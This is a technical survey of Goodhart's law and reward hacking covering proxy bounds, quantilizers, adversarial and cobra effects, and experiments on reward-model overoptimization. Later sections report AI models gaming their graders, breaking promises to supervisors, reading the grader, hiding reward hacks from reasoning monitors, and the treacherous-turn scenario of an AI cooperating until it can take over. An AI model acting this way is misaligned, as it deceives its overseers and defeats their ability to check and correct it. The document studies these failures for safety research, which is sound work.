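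Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used χ² divergence to bound the damage from a proxy when little is known about it beyond its correlation, r, with true reward under a reference policy. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

The bound follows from a short argument. Measure U and V in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. One can then write U = rV + √(1 − r²) · W, where W has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with V under that policy. W may still depend on V in other ways. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of W by at most √χ². Taking averages under the new policy and solving for V gives

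E[V] ≥ (1/r) · (E[U] − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy beats the reference policy, whatever the error looks like in detail. The result has these conditions:

- The correlation r is positive, and the chooser knows it or a lower limit for it.
- U and V have finite variances under the reference policy.
- The new policy never does anything that the reference policy has no chance of doing.

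The guarantee soon fails as selection gets stronger. Suppose U is normally distributed and the chooser keeps a top fraction of options. With a correlation of 0.71, the bound ensures an improvement for the top quarter but not for the top fifth. Ensuring an improvement for the top 0.1% would require a correlation above 0.994. The bound can also be negative for a policy that does very well, so it may lead a chooser to stop unnecessarily.

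When a policy takes many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the limit to its occupancy measure, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and what it does there. Limiting only the actions at each step can fail because small changes accumulate. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time kept its actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

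The idea was tested in five simulated tasks. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. A policy trained on the proxy alone learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving but left cars stuck on the ramps. The table shows median true reward, where higher is better and units differ between tasks.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on occupancy |
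|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For the language model, limiting actions and limiting occupancy are the same thing. These results use the best strength of each limit, which the researchers found by looking at true reward. A developer who can't observe true reward would have to guess the strength, so the figures better reflect the method's potential than its performance in use.

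A follow-up by Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trains the policy against the worst true reward that is compatible with the correlation. With the same units as before, its bound is

E[V] ≥ r · E[U] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[U]²).

This estimate is sharper, and the resulting policies did better than the earlier method's under worst-case rewards. But both bounds become positive at the same point, when E[U] exceeds √((1 − r²) · χ²), so the sharper one doesn't allow any more search before the guarantee against harm fails.

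Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the earlier method still entered situations that the reference policy never reached, where the correlation implies nothing and true reward could be arbitrarily bad. The neural network that the method uses to estimate the density ratio had received too little training, and more training greatly reduced the problem. In the pandemic and insulin tasks the network detected no such situations for any policy, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed them. Limiting movement depends on the chooser measuring that movement accurately, and the ratio is hardest to estimate for the rare options that matter most.

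### How much information a safe goal needs

One could also try to write a proxy good enough that search needs no limit. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much such a proxy would have to contain. In their model, a designer gives an agent a fixed reward function over outcomes. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy that maximizes the reward.

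Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best average true reward of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there. The "primordial value" is the true reward a fully capable agent achieves when it maximizes a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. They assume this is much lower than the contemporary value, because such an agent rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call a result catastrophic if its average true reward is below a threshold between the two baselines.

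Their main theorem is a lower limit on the information, in bits, that the proxy must carry about true reward if the agent is to reach the threshold:

bits ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first coin's chance of heads is the threshold, and the second's is roughly the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the corresponding reward.

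We divide by p because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If only one in a billion groups of outcomes turns out to be reachable, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group, and each group requires its own information.

The size of the requirement depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With a threshold of 0.5, a coin of 0.01 for the primordial case and p of one in a billion, the limit is 2.3 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons. Collecting them would take a great deal of human labour, but they amount to only about 290 megabytes, and text that people have already written also carries information about what they want. Marklund and colleagues have far larger quantities in mind, on the order of millions of terabytes. Reaching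 that scale also requires an enormous D, which means that safe outcomes must be an extremely small share of all outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into categories whose members all have the same reward. They argue that the limit stays just as high, but only if the outcomes in each category are either all reachable or all unreachable. If a broad category such as "the grid keeps running and nobody is hurt" is reachable in almost every environment, p is close to 1 and the limit falls to about 2 bits. The theorem then gives no reason to think the proxy is unsafe, though this doesn't show that it is safe.

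This result is consistent with the proof that independent error can't push selection below the baseline, because the two use different reference distributions. A weak proxy may well lead to a better outcome than a random draw from everything a capable agent could bring about. But in this model most of those outcomes are nearly worthless, and a clumsy agent almost never reaches them. The harm comes from the agent's greater capability, which replaces the familiar range of outcomes with a much worse one.

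Marklund and colleagues prove that for any number of bits, however small, some proxy of that size and some strength of optimization together beat the contemporary value, provided that some of the equally promising uninformed policies are in fact better than others. A KL penalty keeps the agent near those policies. Under very light optimization of this kind, expected true value rises in proportion to the covariance between U and V under the reference distribution, so any positive covariance produces a gain at first. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gain is or where it ends.

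### What the limits cost

The inequality limits good events as much as bad ones, because a rule that makes no assumption about the top scorers can't treat the two differently. If the one-in-a-million top scorers had V = 50 instead of V = −10, the quantilizer with q = 0.001 would pick one only once in 1,000 tries, for an average gain of 0.05. Picking the best of ten million samples would gain almost 50 on average.

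This restricts the tasks for which a cap is useful. If ordinary behaviour completes a task with probability p, a rule that completes it half the time needs a density ratio of at least 1/(2p). A disaster with a reference probability of d can then have a probability as high as d/(2p). To keep that below 1%, disasters must be more than 50 times rarer than successes in the reference distribution. Routine work that people sometimes do very well may meet this condition. A scientific breakthrough that random attempts produce once in a trillion tries almost certainly doesn't, because many disasters will be more common than that in the reference distribution.

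The chooser also has to know how rare disasters are. Suppose a chooser wants to search with a ratio of 1,000 and keep the risk of disaster below 1%. The reference rate must then be below one in 100,000, and to be 95% confident of that, the chooser has to check about 300,000 random options and find no disaster. Anyone who could measure the true value of 300,000 options could take the best of them and ignore the proxy. The cap is useful when evidence about disasters is much easier to get than evidence about quality, as it is when the reference distribution is something people have done for years and the disasters would have been obvious. The cap also assumes that the options don't change, which is doubtful if, for example, teachers learn the pass mark and start teaching to the test.

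Marklund and colleagues suggest correcting the proxy as the agent acts, through feedback from the designer and questions from the agent, instead of settling it in advance. This replaces one move with a large density ratio with several smaller moves, each starting from behaviour that somebody has just checked. Ten moves with a ratio of 10 each can still compound to a ratio of ten billion relative to the original distribution, so the protection comes entirely from the checks, which have to catch a failure while it is still small enough to undo.

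## Adversarial effect: when the options respond to the measure

The bounds on search assume that the pool of options stays the same after the chooser adopts a measure, but people who learn of the measure may change the pool, which is the adversarial effect. In Garrabrant's model, another agent has a goal W that competes with V for the same resources. If that agent knows that the chooser selects on U, it gains by giving options with a high U a high W as well, and these options then tend to have a low V.

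### Misalignment, Campbell's law and cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the cases by whether the chooser offers a reward. If there is no reward, they call the case adversarial misalignment. The agent already has its own goal and selects or alters options knowing that the chooser will later select on the score, as when basketball players exaggerate their height. One form is Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote that the more people use an indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

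The adversarial effect is called a cobra effect when the chooser offers the agent a reward. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, about colonial India. The British authorities paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Formally, the reward changes the agent's goal from W to W + U. In the normal cobra effect, the agent then raises U through a cause that the chooser ignored or assumed was constant, such as the number of cobras people breed.

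In the non-causal cobra effect, the agent selects among existing options without changing them. Suppose a coach who used to pick from local applicants starts paying scouts by the height of the players they send. The scouts search a whole continent and send people with pituitary disorders. The reported heights are accurate, but the scouts have moved the coach's pool far beyond the range of heights to which the measure was fitted.

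An adversary can therefore separate U from V without any special mechanism, by enlarging the ordinary noise, seeking out options where the usual relation fails, or tampering with the proxy directly. In a reply under *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim made the more general claim that every failure involving several agents is also a failure mode of a single agent, and that misaligned goals or poor coordination bring it about.

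### How the Campbell model works

Manheim and Garrabrant give Campbell's law a small formal model. In the notation used so far, the chooser selects on U = V + X. The agent sees this and selects on M = W · X, the product of its own goal and the chooser's error. If W and X are independent, the covariance between the agent's goal and its metric is

Cov(W, M) = E[W²X] − E[W] · E[WX] = E[X] · Var(W).

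Manheim and Garrabrant write that the correlation is zero over all options when X is normal with mean μ, but by the formula this is true only if μ = 0. If W is standard normal and X has mean 1 and variance 1, the correlation is already 0.71 before any selection.

With a mean of zero, the model works as intended. If V, W and X are independent and standard normal, the correlation between W and M is 0 over all options, 0.87 among options with U ≥ 2, and 0.95 among options with U ≥ 4. Now suppose the agent submits only options with M ≥ 1, about one in ten, and the chooser accepts those that score at least 4.

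| Who selects | Average V | Average W |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| The agent only | 0 | 0 |
| The chooser only | 2.2 | 0 |
| The agent, then the chooser | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The agent's selection doesn't raise the average W by itself, because half of the submitted options have a high W and a high X, and the other half have a very low W and a very low X. The chooser's threshold then unknowingly helps the agent by removing nearly all of the second half, since options with a very negative error almost never reach a score of 4. Comparing averages wouldn't reveal the agent's part, because submitted options have the same average V, W and U as any others, but the variance of their errors is about 2.3 instead of 1.

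The chooser loses little V here because the model leaves out the competition between V and W that Garrabrant's version assumes. If each unit of W also took away one unit of something the chooser values but the score doesn't measure, the net result would drop from 2.2 to about 1.

### A test that doesn't depend on motives

Let P_r be the joint distribution of V and U over the options that reach the chooser when everyone involved expects the chooser to use selection rule r. In this model, one way to separate the adversarial effect from the regressional and extremal ones is that P_r changes with r only in the adversarial case.

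In the earlier examples, the faulty device adds 100 to one score in a thousand whether the coach goes by the score or draws lots, and the disc has the same edge under any selection rule. Reported heights do depend on the rule, because players have no reason to lie to a coach who draws lots.

Players respond to the rule they expect, so a coach who secretly switches from height to a skills assessment on the morning of the trials will still find exaggerated heights on the forms. Applying the test therefore requires varying what the agents believe about the rule.

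Pupils who learn that an exam counts may study harder, which changes the distribution and raises V along with U. An adversarial effect requires a response to the rule, but such a response doesn't prove that anyone is hostile or that the chooser loses.

Options can also respond when no agent is involved. A farmer who sprays the same herbicide every year leaves the resistant weeds to reproduce, so next year's weeds depend on this year's rule, even though weeds have no goals and no knowledge of the farmer. Garrabrant's definition excludes this case, but the test includes it. Including it is more useful to a chooser who relies on old data, because data from before the spraying no longer describe the field.

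The causal variant also changes the joint distribution, as when a planner's windmills slow the wind, so the test for the adversarial effect must require that something other than the chooser makes the change.

### Planting options in the reference distribution

If the density ratio is limited to k, selection can make a bad option at most k times as likely as it is in the reference distribution. This bound still holds when an adversary is present, but only relative to the pool the chooser now draws from, while the chooser's evidence that disasters are rare comes from the pool as it was before the adversary changed it.

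Suppose one option in a million is a disaster with a top score, and an adversary then adds more of them until they make up one option in 10,000. The table shows how often a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of scores, chooses a disaster.

| Fraction kept | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| Top 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Top 0.01% | 1% | 100% |

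The density ratio in each row is the same before and after. The adversary can capture the selection by filling only as large a share of the pool as the chooser keeps, so stricter selection makes capture easier. Garrabrant drew the same connection between the adversarial and extremal effects, noting that an adversary can manipulate a few options with extreme scores more easily than all the options.

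A chooser who considers fewer options doesn't limit the adversary's search. If one option in a million is disastrous, a chooser who looks at only 100 has a 0.01% chance of encountering a disastrous one. But an adversary who searches millions of options, finds a disastrous one and adds it to the 100 makes the bad outcome certain.

A reference distribution that nobody can alter anymore would restore the protection. For example, a trading program could quantilize over orders that people placed before anyone knew such a program would exist. The frequencies of those orders are fixed, but their consequences may change, because other traders can learn what the program does and trade against it.

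### Is strong search itself an adversary?

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for an effect that seems not to need a second agent. According to Arbital, a powerful agent that neutrally optimizes U will in effect seek out the places where U exceeds V, because very high values of U are unusually likely to contain upward errors. The agent doesn't have to know V or want to thwart it.

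The article's example has ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. All the estimates are unbiased. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate picks one of the bad five about 90% of the time and gets about −17 on average, compared with −5 for a random pick.

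The article argues that the curse also applies to attempts to guard against it. Suppose designers tell an AI system to treat U as its current estimate of a formal target T, which they hope matches V, and to be cautious wherever it is uncertain about T. The same search can then find places where T itself differs from V. In the article's example, the designers define T by reference to human brains. While the system knows little about brains, it treats a shout of "stop!" as evidence about T. Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that T, as defined, is highest when people get heroin. It is no longer uncertain about T, so it no longer has a reason to listen to the shout.

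A commenter on the article draws a parallel with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Attackers usually find them by following the network's gradient towards the output they want. Optimizing a plan against a neural network that scores plans uses the same computation, so it should find the same kind of flaw even when nobody intends harm.

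On the opposite view, an adversary needs a goal of its own and some model of the selector. Gao and colleagues use the term this way, for a policy that "actively manipulates the proxy". They didn't expect to see the effect in their experiments because they judged their models too weak for such strategies, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could use them. The response test also excludes Yudkowsky's ten actions, because their values and estimates are the same whether the agent chooses the highest estimate or chooses at random.

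Much of this disagreement is about terminology, since Yudkowsky himself calls the optimizer neutral. But a neutral search still differs from an adversary in two practical ways. Among options with the same score, a neutral search chooses without regard to V, whereas an adversary whose goal competes with V prefers the ones that are worse for the chooser. The remedies also differ. Someone running a neutral search can limit the damage by searching less, and gains nothing by hiding the measure from other people. Searching less may not help against an adversary, but hiding the measure sometimes does.

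A strong search most resembles an opponent when designers keep repairing the measure. With ten options, the designers could soon remove every option that scores highest only because of a flaw in the measure. If every possible text were an option, they would in practice never finish, and each repair would direct the search to the next flaw. The designers would find it hard to tell this search from an opponent who studies each repair.

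The article acknowledges that nobody had yet stated convincing conditions for the curse. It cites Garrabrant's observation that under a joint normal distribution, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice. It also notes that a world of truly happy people would contain more smiles than usual, but a world with as many tiny smiling faces as possible would contain almost no happiness. Later theorems on independent error supplied some of the missing conditions.

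### Is the category too broad?

In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Grue_Slinky objects that "adversarial" covers far more than the other categories, and that Garrabrant defines it in terms of agents but the others in terms of statistics. Grue_Slinky later accepted both the category and the mixed definitions, but still wanted to divide it by how someone can get an agent's incentives wrong.

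One proposed division separates rewards whose highest point is in the wrong place from rewards that mislead on the way to the highest point. A tax of 10% on incomes up to some limit and 15% on the whole of any higher income is of the second kind, because a small raise can lower take-home pay. So is the reward in a room-navigation task, where a program learned to walk out of bounds at once because staying in the room mostly lost it points and the designer had set no penalty for leaving. Another possible subtype is corrupted information, as when Fannie Mae executives inflated the mortgage company's reported earnings, on which their bonuses depended.

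These divisions are useful to someone designing a reward, but they don't separate options that respond to the measure from options that don't. The executives changed their reports because of the bonus rule. The navigation program is harder to place, because its behaviour resulted from training on the reward. If the test excluded such programs, it would narrow the category considerably. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had openly acknowledged that the adversarial case was less clear than the others and needed more work.

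### A lucky exploit and a trained policy

A random search that finds an exploit is the easier of the two cases to classify. If one answer in a million has odd formatting that earns a perfect mark from a scoring program, that answer and its mark exist whatever rule is used to choose an answer. The failure is extremal, and the error depends on V, but none of the options changed in response to the measure.

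Training a language model against a fixed reward model is harder to classify, because training changes how often the model produces each answer, and the change depends on the reward. If the options are the current model's answers, their distribution responds to the reward, so every such run is adversarial. If the options are all possible texts, weighted by how often the original model would write them, training only reweights a fixed pool, so it is a form of selection.

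A fixed set of all possible texts doesn't rule out an adversarial effect, because a spammer who rewords an email to get past a filter also picks from that set. The spammer and the training run differ in who changes how often each text appears. Developers who train a model do the selecting themselves, so for them this is only strong search. But if the people who later read the model's answers judge them by confident tone, and training rewarded that tone because earlier raters liked it, the supply of confident answers has changed in response to the readers' own way of judging. Whether the effect is adversarial thus depends on whose selection is in question, and the same model can produce an adversarial effect for its readers but not for its developers.

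A borderline case comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning, talk of hacking fell by 61%, while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training could have produced this by selection alone, but anyone who reads the reasoning to catch shortcuts now faces options that have adapted to that check.

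### A policy that represents its grader

The line is easier to draw if the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the rule to be. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a policy reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Such a policy is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, it behaves exactly like a policy that serves the developers.

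The researchers, from Apollo Research (an AI safety organization) and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs and kept the tasks the same. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 fictional documents, such as memos, style guides and news articles, and trained the model further on them. The documents describe what some authority prefers but never how AI models behave, so the model can't simply copy an example.

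Researchers trained two copies of each model. List comprehensions and for-loops are two ways of writing the same Python code. One copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, and the other learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions measures how far the model follows the grader rather than the leadership. An earlier version of the experiment that described only one authority failed because the model inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

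They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the opposing authority was users, leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less.

In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

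| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, and the late checkpoint usually did what the grader rewarded. It usually broke the promise when leadership wanted honesty and usually kept it when leadership wanted the task finished. The same pattern appeared in a test that gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

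To validate the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, each to please one authority. On short coding tasks, the method identified the right authority every time, though on other tasks the version trained to please users often leaned slightly towards the grader. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, supplied two models that it had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In the other, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

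This experiment in effect varies the rule the model expects and observes whether the options change. The late checkpoint's outputs did change, so it meets the response test much more clearly than a policy that training has merely reweighted. The main weakness is that further training on documents produces a new model, so the conclusion about the original model assumes that only the intended beliefs changed. The trend also comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short.

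It is less clear that such a policy has a goal of its own. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek approval to protect some other aim, for instance to avoid being modified. The researchers' definition covers both cases, and the policy behaves similarly in each while a grader is present. In their shorter account of the study, Højmark and colleagues also distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeker can also behave well while good behaviour scores well. In one example from that account, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray note mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

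Checking the top scorers directly works against the regressional and extremal effects, but it is less reliable when the policy responds to the measure. If the policy takes the check for another grader, the check measures only how the policy behaves when checked. Training on a wider range of situations doesn't necessarily help, because a competent reward-seeker scores well in those too, so training has nothing to correct.

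### The treacherous turn

Garrabrant's most extreme case is the treacherous turn, in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it can win. Here V stands for always doing what people want, U for doing so during training, when the system can't yet take over, and W for whatever the system would do with the world. The system is an adversary under both accounts, because it has a goal that competes with V and it behaves well in training because it expects people to select on that behaviour.

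The process that produced the system need not be adversarial. Training may find a policy that cooperates for strategic reasons by chance, as a random search might find an exploit, because such a policy scores as well as one that cooperates sincerely. From then on, however, the policy itself keeps U high. A large enough sample would expose the fixed flaw of an ordinary false top scorer, but a system that waits for the right moment shows no flaw in any training sample, however large, provided it can tell training apart from a real opportunity.

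### Secret measures and simple ones

Garrabrant wrote that avoiding adversarial problems is very difficult in theory and very poorly understood, and he offered two partial remedies.

The first is secrecy. If an employer doesn't tell staff which figures count, those figures are harder to game. In terms of the response test, secrecy works by making the rule that agents expect differ from the one the chooser uses. Garrabrant thought this might work against adversaries of limited ability but probably not against superintelligent ones.

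There are good reasons to agree with him. Every visible decision reveals information about the rule. An observed acceptance or rejection carries at most one bit, so singling out one rule among a thousand candidates takes at least ten decisions, which isn't many. A policy in training gets a score for every attempt. Capable systems can also look for the measure directly. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grader itself in up to a third of samples on tests designed to elicit reward-seeking. Secrecy has a drawback even when it holds, because a hidden measure can't encourage good responses, such as pupils studying for an exam. It also doesn't address noise or extrapolation.

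The second remedy is to choose such a simple proxy and optimize it so hard that an adversary has little control over the winning option. Garrabrant's example is a search for a way to reach Mars. If the search accepts any plan that seems likely to succeed, an adversary can propose one that builds a superintelligence, which gets people to Mars but also kills them. If the search looks only for the fastest possible trip, anything extra an adversary adds to a plan may slow the trip, so that a plan without it wins.

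If the baggage adds five days to a trip, the adversary's plan loses only when the search has found a clean plan within five days of the fastest one possible, so the remedy requires very strong search. The remedy also requires the baggage to slow the plan down, which Garrabrant thought was only "maybe" true for the superintelligence.

He stressed that this was just the plan he had, not a good one. The fastest trip probably involves acceleration that would kill the passengers, so the remedy replaces an adversarial failure with an extremal one. A quantilizer has the opposite problem. It accepts any plan in the top fraction, which avoids the most extreme trips but leaves the adversary five days, or fifty, to hide something. Someone who faces both dangers has to consider both when deciding how hard to search.

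## Telling the effects apart in experiments

The remedies for the different effects can conflict, so when a search goes wrong, it matters which effect is responsible. Searching less helps if the relation between proxy and value fails among the top-ranked options, loses value if the error is ordinary noise, and may do nothing against an adversary who has planted options in the pool. The definitions suggest four tests. An experimenter can track true value as the search grows, remeasure the winners, refit the proxy on them, or change the rule and see whether the options change too. Most of these tests need some access to true value, and researchers usually use a large reward model in place of people to provide it.

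### The shape of the curve

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If a proxy overstates every option by the same amount, the winner is the same as it would be without the error. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this to describe a search with a single function. Let Q(u) be the average true value of the options at quantile u of the score, so that Q(0.99) describes options that outscore 99% of the others. The winner of n draws then has an expected true value of

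∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.

The winner's expected value is a weighted average of Q, and the weight shifts towards the top quantiles as n grows. At n = 64, about half of the weight is above the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues prove that the winner's expected value has no more turning points than Q, so this value can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere.

Whether Q starts to fall depends on the proxy's error. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and the proxy scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, plus an error. The theorems in *Whether or Where?* imply the following limits as n grows.

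| Error | Share of winners that are right |
|---|---|
| Normal, the same for all answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Exponential tails (Laplace, scale 0.5), the same for all answers | Levels off at 76% |
| Heavy-tailed, the same for all answers | Rises, then returns to 30% |
| Normal, with a larger spread for wrong answers | Ends at 0% |

In line with the earlier proof, only the last row, where the error depends on whether the answer is right, ends below the baseline. A result below the baseline therefore rules out independent error, as long as the pool is unchanged.

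The other shapes are consistent with more explanations. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four that Khalaf and colleagues derived in 2025 (steady improvement, a rise and fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement) and notes that an imperfect proxy doesn't guarantee any particular one. A curve that looks flat may still be rising, since gains under normal error grow only as √(log n). A rising curve may turn down later, because n draws provide little information about quantiles above 1 − 1/n. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the curve was still rising at n = 512 when the error followed a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is formally heavy-tailed but close to normal. In theory the gain over a random pick eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/30), but that factor doesn't reach one tenth until n is about 10³⁰.

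A fall in the winners' average true value back to the baseline is also ambiguous. The faulty device and the change in regime gave almost identical averages at every threshold, although only the device's error was independent of true value. The distribution of true value among the winners separates the two. In the reference distribution, 16% of options have a true value of at least 1. Among options that pass a threshold of 4, the share is 18% with the faulty device and zero with the change in regime. Selection with independent error can never lower the share of options above a given true value, so the zero shows that the error depends on true value, even though the average is at the baseline. The test needs few winners, since with the faulty device the chance that none of 20 winners has a true value of at least 1 is under 2%.

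### Two results below the baseline

Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems, then kept the answers fixed and varied only what the reward models read. One reward model, Tulu, worked well when it read both the question and the answer. When it read the answer alone, the share of problems where the highest-scoring of n answers was correct peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. The answers in the top 1% of its scores were right less often than the average answer. When the researchers kept a place for the question but masked its text, the fall was under 1 point and not statistically significant. Because the answers were the same in each condition, this suggests that the failure came from an unfamiliar input format rather than a lack of information, which would make it an extremal effect.

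Such failures seem to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues found few in existing collections of answers from several models and subjects, and all of those were in code generation. But the public collection they reused had only 32 answers per question, so that part of the evidence doesn't cover strong search.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) report a much larger fall in accuracy, from 50% to 7%. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes/no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was right. Independent error could not have caused this fall if training had only favoured high-scoring answers from the original model.

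The problem was that the reward kept rising with answer length up to about 308 words, more than fits in the 256-token limit. The trained model filled the limit, and the share of answers that ended with the required "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" dropped from 90% to 11%. Padding and the final line competed for the same tokens, much as valued attributes compete for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The drop doesn't show whether the model had also learned to avoid committing itself. Sahoo and Shenk suggest retesting the trained model with a higher limit.

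### Measuring the winners again

An experimenter can score the winners again with a second measure whose error is independent and averages zero. The average drop from the first score to the second is the disappointment, or how much the first scores overstated the winners' true value, and the experimenter can compare it with the shrinkage formula's prediction. A bigger drop than predicted means that the error isn't normal or that the relation between score and true value has changed at the top.

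A second measure with independent error is hard to find. A trained reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so repeating the measurement doesn't help, and two reward models trained on similar data share many errors. Suppose that true value has a variance of 1 and that each measure's error has a shared part and a private part, each with a variance of 0.5. Options with a first score of 4 then have an average second score of 3 and an average true value of 2. An experimenter who took the drop of 1 for the whole error would miss half of it. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason why results from a synthetic set-up might not carry over to real ones.

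A diagnostic can also fail together with the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect answers that only looked lawyerly, but it used the same three features as the reward, and length dominated it. After training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. They conclude that a diagnostic has to be structurally independent of the proxy. In their case, a check against a database of court decisions would qualify, because padding an answer doesn't make its citations real.

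### Refitting the proxy on the winners

If the noise is normal and independent of the true value V, selecting options by the proxy U doesn't change the line that predicts V from U. An experimenter who measures V for the selected options and fits a new line should therefore get the same line.

Under an extremal effect, the new line differs from the original. In the earlier example with the omitted cubic term, V = x − 0.02x³, the original line rises by 0.95 per unit of x. A line fitted to options spread evenly between x = 4 and x = 8 falls by about 1.2 per unit of x, which indicates that lowering x would raise V.

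Heavy-tailed noise can look like an extremal effect in this test, because a line fitted to the faulty device's top scorers also differs greatly from the original line. The distribution of true value among the winners can help separate the two cases. Refitting corrects only the errors the search has already found, so a stronger search may require refitting again.

### Changing or hiding the rule

An experimenter can test for the adversarial effect by telling two groups of agents that different rules apply and then comparing what they submit. Højmark and colleagues did this with copies of a language model.

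Best-of-n on a frozen model is a simpler comparison because the proxy ranks the answers but doesn't affect how they are generated. Any decline in true reward must then come from noise or an extremal effect. If training against the same proxy gives lower true reward than best-of-n at the same proxy score, training may have produced worse answers than the fixed pool contains. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked similar in this comparison. Training had a larger gap between proxy and true reward at first, but its true reward then reached a higher peak. They also trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. If the policies had learned to exploit the proxy, the larger one would probably have exploited it more, but the gap was almost the same for both.

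A reader of Mateusz's typology suggested another natural comparison, in which new language models improve on a benchmark published before their training but not on one published afterwards. Developers can't have tuned a model to a test that didn't yet exist, so a later test acts as a hidden rule. But the later test may also be harder or cover different skills, which could also explain a difference in scores.

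If an experiment finds no response from agents, that is weak evidence against an adversarial effect. The agents may not have noticed the rule, may not yet be able to exploit it, or may be waiting for a better opportunity.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one the gold model scored higher as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, and left out two smaller ones that did little better than chance. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score.

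One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score described a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher than the sponge's, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are noisy. The gold model, which stands in for true value, also has errors, since it rated the pothole above the sponge.

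Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. They fitted these two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

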